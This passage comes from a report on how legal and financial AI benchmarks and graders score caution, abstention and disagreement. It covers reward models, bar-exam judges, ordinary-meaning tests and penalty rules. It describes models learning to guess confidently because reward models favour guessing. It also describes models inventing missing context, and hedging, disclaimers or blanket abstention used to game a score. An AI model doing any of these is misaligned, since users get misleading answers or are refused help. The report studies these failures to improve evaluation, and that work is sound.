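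The test also depends on the judgement of the AI coder that made the original classification. A person with financial training independently classified 50 of the answers and agreed closely with the coder on which were wrong (kappa 0.90). The distinction between the two kinds of error is less certain. The person agreed with the coder on all 15 silent readings in the sample, but a coder from another model family called 10 of them mislabels.

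### What reward models prefer

Graders also influence how models behave. Developers use a grader called a *reward model* to score answers, and they train another model to produce answers that score highly. If the reward model gives a higher score to a confident guess than to a justified abstention, the trained model will probably learn to guess.

Franzone and colleagues tested this with 100 expert-written questions about the Victorian Criminal Charge Book, a guide for judges in the Australian state of Victoria. Each question came with six sets of ten passages. Three sets included the passage that supports the answer, and three left out that passage and everything else on its topic. Four models answered each question with all six sets.

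The researchers then paired answers to the same version and used an AI judge's labels to decide which should rank higher. If the supporting passage was missing, they ranked an abstention above any attempt. If it was present, they ranked an attempt above an abstention and compared two attempts on support, correctness and completeness. This produced 1,220 pairs, including 610 in which an attempt should rank above an abstention and 347 in which an abstention should rank above an attempt.

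Without extra training, the reward models were poor at recognising when abstention was justified. The clearest figures come from ContextualJudgeBench, a general, non-legal benchmark that Franzone and colleagues also used. The table shows how often each model preferred the right response, where 50% is chance.

| Reward model | Evidence sufficient, should answer | Evidence missing, should abstain |
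|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-8B | 70.0% | 2.0% |
| SFR-Judge-8B | 56.8% | 50.0% |
| Gemma 2-2B | 93.0% | 32.0% |
| Gemma 2-2B, after training | 93.0% | 68.0% |
| Ministral-8B | 74.4% | 30.0% |
| Ministral-8B, after training | 93.0% | 78.0% |

Most of the untrained models preferred an answer whether or not the evidence supported one. Skywork, which was built specifically as a reward model, almost never preferred abstention when it was justified. Training on pairs from both benchmarks helped a lot, and did not make the two models in the table favour abstention when they should answer. But each percentage is based on only about 50 pairs.

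On the legal pairs, untrained Gemma and Ministral chose correctly 61.8% and 59.3% of the time. Both scored below the roughly 64% expected from a rule that always prefers an attempt to an abstention and chooses at random between two attempts. That rule would beat chance because attempts should win more often than abstentions in this test.

Answer length complicates the results because many reward models score an answer by summing the log probabilities of its tokens, so every extra token lowers the score. In the legal pairs, abstentions averaged about 11 tokens and the competing attempts about 100, which would give abstentions a large advantage regardless of the evidence. For their legal test, Franzone and colleagues therefore used the average score per token instead of the sum. They also used Ministral to rewrite responses so that both in each pair were similar in length.

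Training on the original legal pairs raised Ministral's accuracy only from 59.3% to 61.9%. Training on the rewritten pairs raised it to 81.8%, and adding the general pairs brought it to 84.9%. Part of this gain may come from learning to recognise the style of the rewritten text, because Ministral also rewrote the test pairs. The improvement on the general benchmark is better evidence that the models learned something about abstention.

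The labels are also limited as a measure of disclosure, because an answer that warns that the passages are insufficient but still gives a conclusion counts as an attempt, just like an unqualified guess. If the supporting passage is missing, the two answers tie and the researchers discard the pair. A reward model trained on this data therefore isn't directly trained to prefer the answer with the warning.

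### When qualified examiners disagree

Graders can misapply the right standard, and experts sometimes disagree about the standard itself. Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues (2026), in *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners*, had three trained examiners and 26 AI judges grade the same 15 answers to a mock Thai bar exam. All the graders had the same question, official grading rules and model answer.

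The examiners agreed well on the ten answers to two of the questions. Krippendorff's alpha, which can be read much like kappa, was 0.75. On the five answers to the remaining question, alpha was −0.34, worse than chance. That question concerned a company director's authority. Some candidates reached the right conclusion but cited only the general rule, omitting the good-faith exception that decides the case. The grading rules don't specify how to mark this omission. One examiner gave such answers 1 or 2 points out of 10, while the other two gave them 6 to 8.

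None of the 26 AI judges reproduced the strict examiner's reading. On the three most disputed answers, 22 judges gave average marks in or near the two lenient examiners' range, and three gave averages between that range and the strict examiner's. GPT-5.4 Nano's average of 2.33 was close to the strict examiner's marks, but its marks were not consistently within that examiner's range.

Three answers to one question are very little evidence, and the strict examiner may be unusual. But the study shows a problem with choosing a judge by its average agreement with experts, as PRBench did. A judge that shared the strict examiner's reading would agree less with the panel than one that followed the majority, so it would not be chosen. The chosen judge would have a high agreement score, but its grade would not show that a qualified examiner would have failed the answer. Across all 15 answers, three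 of the AI judges agreed with one another more than the examiners did (an alpha of 0.77 compared with 0.36), but only because those judges took the same side.

### Ordinary meaning

US judges often interpret a statute or contract by asking how ordinary English speakers would understand it. In an insurance case about whether installing an in-ground trampoline counted as "landscaping", Judge Kevin Newsom asked ChatGPT about the word's ordinary meaning. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) points out that this assumes the question has one correct answer, and that most critics have asked only whether a model can supply it.

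A benchmark with one reference answer per question makes the same assumption. *Not ready for the bench* (Purushothama, Min and colleagues, 2025) instead compared models with the spread of human judgments. It found that small changes to the prompt changed the models' interpretations, and that even the best models only weakly predicted what people thought. *Prompting from the bench* (2025), by the same researchers, gives detailed figures.

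The study used 138 insurance scenarios that more than 1,300 Americans had judged for earlier research, with about 30 judgments per scenario. In one, a policy covers accessories "in or on the car", and an accident damages the driver's GPS device. People could answer that the policy covered the loss, that it didn't, or that they couldn't decide. Fifteen models answered nine wordings of the question for every scenario, such as "is John covered?", "is John not covered?" and "do you agree that John is covered?"

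Only 9 of the 2,070 combinations of model and scenario produced the same judgment in all nine wordings. That figure overstates the problem somewhat, because in one wording the model must say whether it *disagrees* that John is *not* covered, which many people would also get wrong. GPT-4, the strongest model in the test, gave the same judgment in at least eight of the nine wordings for about half the scenarios. The earlier study did not test people on all nine wordings, so there is no human figure for comparison. Still, the share of scenarios that a 70-billion-parameter Llama model judged to be covered changed by more than 40 percentage points when "covered" became "not covered" in the question "do you agree that John is covered?"

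GPT-4 also matched people best. With the simplest wording, its probabilities explained 60% of the variation in the share of people who answered "covered" ($R^2 = 0.60$). They predicted the majority's answer in 83% of scenarios, compared with 61% for always answering "covered". However, the researchers used the human answers to set GPT-4's cut-off. In one scenario about water damage, GPT-4 strongly favoured "covered", although only 17% of people chose it.

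All these models are old, and most were small, so newer ones may be more consistent. Answers can also change without any change in wording. In *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025) put 500 hard questions from real cases to models including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5. Even at temperature zero, the models sometimes named a different winner when asked the same question again. If a benchmark asks such a question once and compares the reply with one reference answer, the score depends partly on chance.

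### Majority labels, shares and computed readings

When people disagree, a benchmark designer can use the majority view as the reference answer. This is simple and works well if the minority is mistaken. But it treats a 16–14 split like a unanimous vote, which is particularly damaging for tests of calibration. Suppose 18 of 30 people think a policy covers a loss. The table shows the squared error for three models against the majority label (1 for "covered") and against the share of people who chose it (0.6). Lower is better.

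| Model's stated probability of "covered" | Error against the majority label | Error against the share |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.16 | 0 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| 100% | 0 | 0.16 |

When answers are scored against the majority label, a model that claims certainty gets the best score and one that correctly reports the disagreement gets the worst. A model tuned to do well on such a benchmark would learn to hide that disagreement from its users.

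Using the share as the reference fixes this, but it needs many more judgments. The 138 insurance scenarios took about 4,000 judgments, or about 30 per scenario. Practising lawyers would cost far more than members of the public. Even 30 people give only a rough estimate. If 60% of them say "covered", the share in the wider population could plausibly be anywhere from about 42% to 78%. With three bar examiners, the share can only be 0, a third, two thirds or 1.

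Scoring a model against a share also treats the popular answer as the correct one. This is reasonable for ordinary meaning, where the question is what people think, but not for settled law. If eight lawyers out of ten forgot that a claim against a city needs a notice within 90 days, a model that applied the rule would lose marks. From the share alone, a reader can't tell a text with two defensible readings from a clear rule that many people get wrong.

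Designers can avoid both problems by using only questions where they can compute the answer under each reading, as Yadav and colleagues do with fund returns. Graders don't need to vote on whether the Direct plan returned 14.72%. But this excludes questions that no formula can settle, such as whether a trampoline is landscaping or how serious it is to omit a good-faith exception. The benchmark would cover the ambiguities that are easiest to define, so a good score would be weak evidence that a model notices contestable words in a contract. The designer must also list the readings in advance, and a sensible interpretation missing from the list would count as an error.

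Even with computed answers, a benchmark may need a grader that can read the response's text. The two HDFC plans differ by barely more than the tolerance, so a slightly inaccurate figure could match either plan. Yadav and colleagues therefore scored the plan by the label in the answer instead of the number.

When experts still disagree on a question, a benchmark could accept either reading if the answer states which one it uses and mentions the other. For example, an answer about the trampoline could get credit for saying "probably covered, but the insurer could argue that landscaping means only plants and soil". The judge's instructions would have to require this explicitly, unlike those that led GPT-6.1 Sol to pass most answers that chose a reading without saying so. Yadav and colleagues suggest this requirement but have not tested whether an AI judge can apply it.

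## Telling justified caution from indiscriminate hedging

If a benchmark gives credit for mentioning a second interpretation, a model could earn that credit by mentioning one in every answer. One way to check a scoring rule for this weakness is to calculate the score of a model that is always cautious. Such a model needs no knowledge of law or finance, so any marks it earns come from caution alone.

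### A model that always answers "none of these"

In Demir's altered version of CaseHOLD, 31.4% of the items list no correct holding. A model that always chose "none of these" would have the best possible wrong-pick rate, 0%, but its false-abstention rate would be 100% and its accuracy 31.4%.

The table compares it with four models that Demir tested. The first column of figures is 100% minus the wrong-pick rate.

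| Model | Said "none" when no holding was correct | Said "none" when one was correct | Difference | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "none" | 100% | 100% | 0 | 31.4% |
| Qwen3-8B, before training | 78.2% | 58.1% | 20.1 | 43.6% |
| Jev | 69.9% | 26.2% | 43.7 | 63.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.2% | 4.2% | 58.0 | 78.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.4% | 2.1% | 12.3 | 50.1% |

The always-cautious model ranks first on the first column alone but last on the difference between the two columns, while Gemini moves from fourth to first. A model that answered "none" at random would also have a difference of about zero, however often it gave that answer, because it would give it equally often in both groups of items. A large difference therefore means that the model's abstentions depend on whether the right holding is present.

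Qwen3-8B before training is the closest real example here of an always-cautious model. Demir's figures imply that it still made about 17 wrong citations per 100 items, often when the right holding was on the list, compared with about 19 for Gemini. Qwen also abstained unnecessarily on about 40 items per 100, compared with 3 for Gemini.

### Choosing the cost ratio

Under Demir's cost rule, a wrong citation costs as much as $k$ unnecessary reviews. The always-cautious model makes no wrong citations, so it costs about 68.6 per 100 items for any value of $k$. Gemini alone costs $18.4k + 3.0$, so the two are equal when

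$$k = \frac{68.6 - 3.0}{18.4} \approx 3.6.$$

If a wrong citation is more than about 3.6 times as bad as an unnecessary review, the rule ranks a model that never identifies a holding above Gemini, the most accurate generative model in the study. Accepting Gemini's answer only when pplx-decider agrees raises this threshold to about 5.9. At $k = 10$, the model that never identifies a holding still has the lowest penalty, at 68.6, compared with 106.7 for the pair and 187.0 for Gemini alone.

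A model that always abstains leaves the lawyer to find every holding without help, so 68.6 is roughly the penalty for having no tool. If a false citation is ten times as bad as a lookup, a tool that gets nearly one citation in five wrong isn't worth using unchecked. A benchmark that reports penalties should print this baseline next to its results, because even the best tool tested can be worse than no tool.

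The baseline also depends on how the test counts reviews and on how many items lack a correct holding. The rule adds no penalty for reviewing items without a correct holding. If every review counted, the always-cautious model's total penalty would be 100 and the break-even with Gemini would rise to about 4.2. The share of items without a correct holding matters more. If it were only 5% and Gemini's error rates stayed the same, Gemini would be the better choice up to a $k$ of about 8.

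A firm therefore needs to estimate how often its searches miss the right authority before it can choose a sensible ratio. It should also choose the ratio before seeing the results, since a vendor could otherwise pick whichever value favours its product.

### Listing every possible gap

F2, the main score in *InsufficiencyBench*, penalises an unnecessary gap only lightly. The benchmark has eight categories of missing element. Suppose a question lacks one of them and the model lists all eight. It names the missing element and seven that aren't missing, so

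$$F_2 = \frac{5 \times 1}{5 \times 1 + 4 \times 0 + 7} = 0.42.$$

The best of the ten models tested scored 0.46. If three elements from different categories were missing, the same list would score $15/(15+5) = 0.75$.

These figures are only illustrative, because they assume that the marker accepts a category name such as "jurisdiction" as identifying the gap. A marker who required "the state where you fell" would give the list a much lower score. The reported scores suggest that the actual marking is fairly strict. If category names counted and questions often lacked more than one element, a bare list should easily score above 0.46, yet none of the ten models did, even though some hedged indiscriminately.

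F2 also can't reward a model for answering a complete question directly. When nothing is missing, F2 is 0 if the model flags anything and undefined ($0/0$) if it flags nothing, so complete questions need a separate score.

### What a standard warning earns on a rubric

A model could add the same warning to every legal answer: "This is general information, not legal advice. Laws vary, so consult a qualified lawyer." The table compares this warning, or a financial equivalent, with the definitions that Akyürek and colleagues gave the experts who wrote PRBench's criteria.

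| Part of the definition | Field | Would the warning satisfy it? |
|---|---|---|
| Includes disclaimers where necessary | Law | Yes |
| Respects the limits on unauthorised practice | Law | Probably |
| Flags limitations | Law | Yes, unless the criterion names a particular limitation |
| Avoids misleading or unsafe advice | Law | No, this depends on the rest of the answer |
| Describes risks connected to the request or method | Finance | Only if the criterion is loosely worded |
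| States assumptions, asks questions or sets out scenarios | Both | No |

The legal disclosure category therefore looks the easiest to satisfy with a stock sentence, and Handling Uncertainty the hardest. But this depends heavily on the individual criteria, which can be far narrower than the category definitions. For example, the bank task's disclosure criterion requires two specific cut-off times, which a general warning would not include.

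A researcher could measure the effect directly by adding the same warning to every answer and grading the answers again. Any consistent rise in a model's score would come from the warning alone. The main score falls only if the added text triggers a negative criterion, so a model can add needless disclaimers without losing points if the rubric has no negative criterion for them.

Akyürek and colleagues' data on answer length suggest that padding doesn't guarantee a high score. GPT-OSS 120B, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the longest answers, nearly twice as long as the best answers. Kimi K2 Thinking scored about as well in finance as Claude Sonnet 4.5 with much shorter answers. But these comparisons are between different models, and a weak model may write a lot and still score badly for other reasons, so they don't show whether the same model would score higher by writing more.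 Two sentences of warnings would also barely change an answer's length.

### Subtracting marks for errors

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduces a factual benchmark that subtracts marks for wrong answers. It comes from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. Models answer 6,000 short questions from memory, in six fields including law and business. One example question in the grading instructions is which county contained the farm at issue in an Arkansas case, *Loveless v. Diehl*. The correct answer is Faulkner County, and a model that answers Polk County loses a mark.

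If $c$ answers are correct, $p$ partly correct and $i$ incorrect, and the model declines to answer $a$ questions, the score is

$$100 \times \frac{c - i}{c + p + i + a}.$$

A model that never answers scores 0. When the benchmark launched, that would have ranked it fourth of 37, because only three of the 36 models tested scored above zero. The best, Claude 4.1 Opus, scored 4.8. Every model tested attempted at least 42% of the questions.

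Scores have risen a lot since then. On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, released in October 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon leads with 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. Easier questions can't explain the improvement, because v1.1 leaves out questions that had become too easy, which lowers most models' scores.

These totals cover all six fields, not law or business alone. Artificial Analysis shows results by field on a colour scale that runs from the lowest score in that field to the highest, so the colours show how models compare but not their actual scores. At launch, Claude 4.1 Opus led in law and GPT-5.1 in business. Jackson and colleagues have published a tenth of the questions but warn that this sample is too small for reliable results by field.

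The leading models reach similar totals in different ways. Fable 5.1 answers 68% of the questions correctly, so its score of 46 implies that it gets about 22% wrong. Carbon scores 54 and gives a wrong answer to only 11% of the questions it doesn't get right, which implies that it gets about 59% of all questions right and 5% wrong. The table shows how the size of the penalty affects the comparison. The figures are approximate because they come from rounded results, and the 2025 models took the original version of the test.

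| Model | Correct | Wrong | Score, penalty 0.5 | Score, penalty 1 | Score, penalty 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59% | 5% | 56 | 54 | 45 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 57 | 46 | 2 |
| Claude 4.1 Opus (2025) | 36% | 31% | 20 | 5 | −58 |
| GPT-5, high reasoning (2025) | 39% | 49% | 14 | −10 | −109 |
| Never answers | 0% | 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Jackson and colleagues suggest lowering the penalty to 0.5 in a future version, partly so that a model that never answers doesn't rank so high. That would work, but it would also reward answers given with as little as 34% confidence, which seems like the wrong change for legal research. At a penalty of 3, a model that never answers would beat both 2025 models in the table, which is fair given how often they were wrong.

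The penalty of 1 makes answering worthwhile above 50% confidence, but the prompt doesn't state the penalty. It tells the model to be clear if it doesn't know the answer, because "it is better that you say this than get the wrong answer". The model can't work out from this how confident it needs to be before answering. Kalai and colleagues' open rubrics address this problem.

The grading also leaves a small loophole for hedging. If a model says it doesn't know but that the answer could be one of two people, the grader counts the question as not attempted, whether or not either name is right. The model can't gain marks this way, but it also loses none for giving the user a wrong name.

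### Matched controls and other remedies

When a benchmark penalises wrong answers, a needlessly cautious model loses only the marks it could have earned by answering. Matched controls, which are complete versions of the deficient questions, test for needless caution directly. InsufficiencyBench has 144 deficient questions and 58 complete ones, so a model that flagged a gap in all 202 would be correct on about 71% of them. The complete questions are useful only if the benchmark scores them separately or requires the model to get both versions of a question right.

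| Behaviour | Deficient questions flagged | Complete questions answered | Share of all 202 right | Pairs with both right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always flags a gap | 100% | 0% | 71% | 0% |
| Always answers | 0% | 100% | 29% | 0% |
| Flags half at random | 50% | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| Right 80% of the time on each | 80% | 80% | 80% | 64% |

The last column pairs each deficient question with its complete version and, in the bottom two rows, assumes that the model's errors on the two versions are independent. A model that always answers and a model that always flags a gap both score zero on these pairs, so a benchmark should also publish the error rate on each version to distinguish them. A firm that fears false citations and a help line worried about unhelpful refusals will weigh those two rates differently.

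Good controls are difficult to write in law. The wet-floor question might look complete once it names New York and a private owner, but the time limit may also depend on whether the person was a child when injured. A model that asks about the person's age isn't necessarily hedging. The benchmark needs a workable standard for when a question is complete, such as whether a practising lawyer would answer it without asking anything else.

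Another remedy is to give credit only if the model identifies the specific gap. On RealFin, this rule would remove most of GPT-OSS-120B's credit, because the model seldom named the missing premise. For the wet-floor question, "the law varies by state" would earn no credit, while "if a city owned the building, you may have had only 90 days to give notice" would earn full credit. Requiring the model to explain why each gap matters also makes long lists of possible gaps less effective at raising its score.

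If a model returns probabilities, a benchmark can also publish its full trade-off curve instead of one pair of error rates. Demir did this for the four decision models by varying their abstention threshold. Lowering the threshold to zero turns any of them into the always-cautious model, so every curve ends at the same point. How quickly the curve rises before that point shows whether the model abstains on the right items first.

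The curves show how models compare at the same level of caution. Pplx-decider and d1-ultra both recognised more of the items without a correct holding than every generative model except Gemini, when compared at that model's false-abstention rate. An ordinary generative model gives only one point on such a graph unless it also outputs a confidence level or is tested under several sets of instructions.

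### How training affects caution

All these remedies assume that a model's caution is stable enough to measure. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on more than 35,000 unanswerable questions from 20 datasets. Two models with extra training in reasoning abstained 24% less on average than the versions without it. They often invented the missing context, and some gave a definite final answer after expressing doubt in their reasoning. Letting them reason for longer made them more accurate on answerable questions but generally even less likely to abstain.

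These were small open models by current standards, so the 24% should not serve as an estimate for today's systems. Newer evidence in law is mixed. In CALRK-Bench, when part of the law was missing, more reasoning made GPT-5 and Qwen3-30B less accurate, but not Gemini 3 Flash.

Kirichenko and colleagues also compared versions of one model from successive stages of training. Training as a whole made the model more accurate and better at abstaining on most kinds of question, but not on those with missing context, which most resemble a client's incomplete story. The last stage, which rewards answers that a program verifies as correct, reduced abstention. This fits Kalai and colleagues' argument that models learn to guess when guessing is rewarded.

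AbstentionBench has the weakness described at the start of this section. Its main measure is recall, the share of unanswerable questions on which the model abstained, so a model that abstained on every question would score 100%. Kirichenko and colleagues chose recall because the models they tested seldom abstained when they should have answered, and they also measured precision. That choice is reasonable for those models, but training a new model to raise its recall could produce one that hedges on everything.

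### How wording affects caution

Small changes to the prompt can affect a model's caution as much as training does. In the current version of *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, Ling, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested three recent models, including GPT-5.4-nano, on 1,000 logic problems with the options "true" and "false". When they added "unknown" as a third option, which was never the right answer, accuracy fell by 19.8 percentage points on average and the models chose "unknown" 34.5% of the time.

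The word itself hardly mattered, since replacing "unknown" with "triangular" or "cerulean" changed the abstention rate by at most 6.2 points. One model wrote that it would use "cerulean" as "a placeholder for uncertainty". The abstentions were also fairly consistent. When Ling and colleagues repeated the problems on which a model had abstained, it abstained all three times on 66% of them. The models also chose "unknown" much more often on other problems where it was correct, so they were partly responding to real gaps in the problems.

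Ling and colleagues argue that the models were denying abilities they had, because they got about 66% of the abandoned problems right once the extra option was removed. But guessing alone would give 50%. If the models could solve a share $x$ of these problems and guessed the rest, then $x + (1-x)/2 = 0.66$, so $x$ is only 0.32. Many of the abstentions may therefore have reflected genuine doubt. Whether they were mistakes also depends on the penalty for errors. With a 66% chance of being right, a model should answer if an error loses one mark and abstain if it loses three.

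On ordinary multiple-choice questions with four options, adding "unknown" made little difference. This is reassuring for Demir's test, which adds "none of these" to five holdings. Contract questions with the labels "supported", "contradicted" and "not mentioned" are more like the logic problems. In the small ContractNLI comparison, Claude Sonnet 5 was the best of four models at recognising statements that a contract didn't mention and the worst at recognising those it contradicted. Overusing "not mentioned" would produce this pattern, although other explanations are possible.

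According to Demir, the benchmark *TypedBench* (2026) found that the phrasing of a question also affects decision models' calibration. A firm that sets a model to abstain whenever "none" has a probability above 20% should therefore retest that threshold after rewriting the prompt.

Telling a model to be careful does not always work. In Kirichenko and colleagues' tests, models abstained more often when given a carefully written system prompt, which sets a model's general instructions. But Demir cites a legal study in which most models produced arguments even after the researchers told them to stop if the facts provided no basis for an argument.

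### What one prompt can establish

Demir used one prompt for the generative models and one for the decision models. He reports a wrong-pick rate of 37.8% for Gemini, with a 95% confidence interval from 35.5% to 40.1%. The interval accounts for the limited number of test items but not for the wording of the prompt. A different prompt could move the rate well outside that range, and the published results don't show how far.

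A single ordinary prompt is still enough to show that a failure occurs. If Claude Haiku 5.5 responds to a plain request by picking a wrong holding in 81% of the items that offer no correct holding, users who write similar requests are at risk, even if a better prompt would help. A low error rate under one prompt is weaker evidence of safety, because a lawyer may phrase the question differently.

Large differences between models are also more likely than small ones to persist when the prompt is reworded. Haiku's rate is 43 points higher than Gemini's, so only an unusually large wording effect would reverse their order. Jev's rate is less than 8 points lower than Gemini's, so changing a few words might reverse theirs. A researcher could test this by writing five or six versions of the prompt before seeing any results, running each model on all of them and reporting the range of both error rates.
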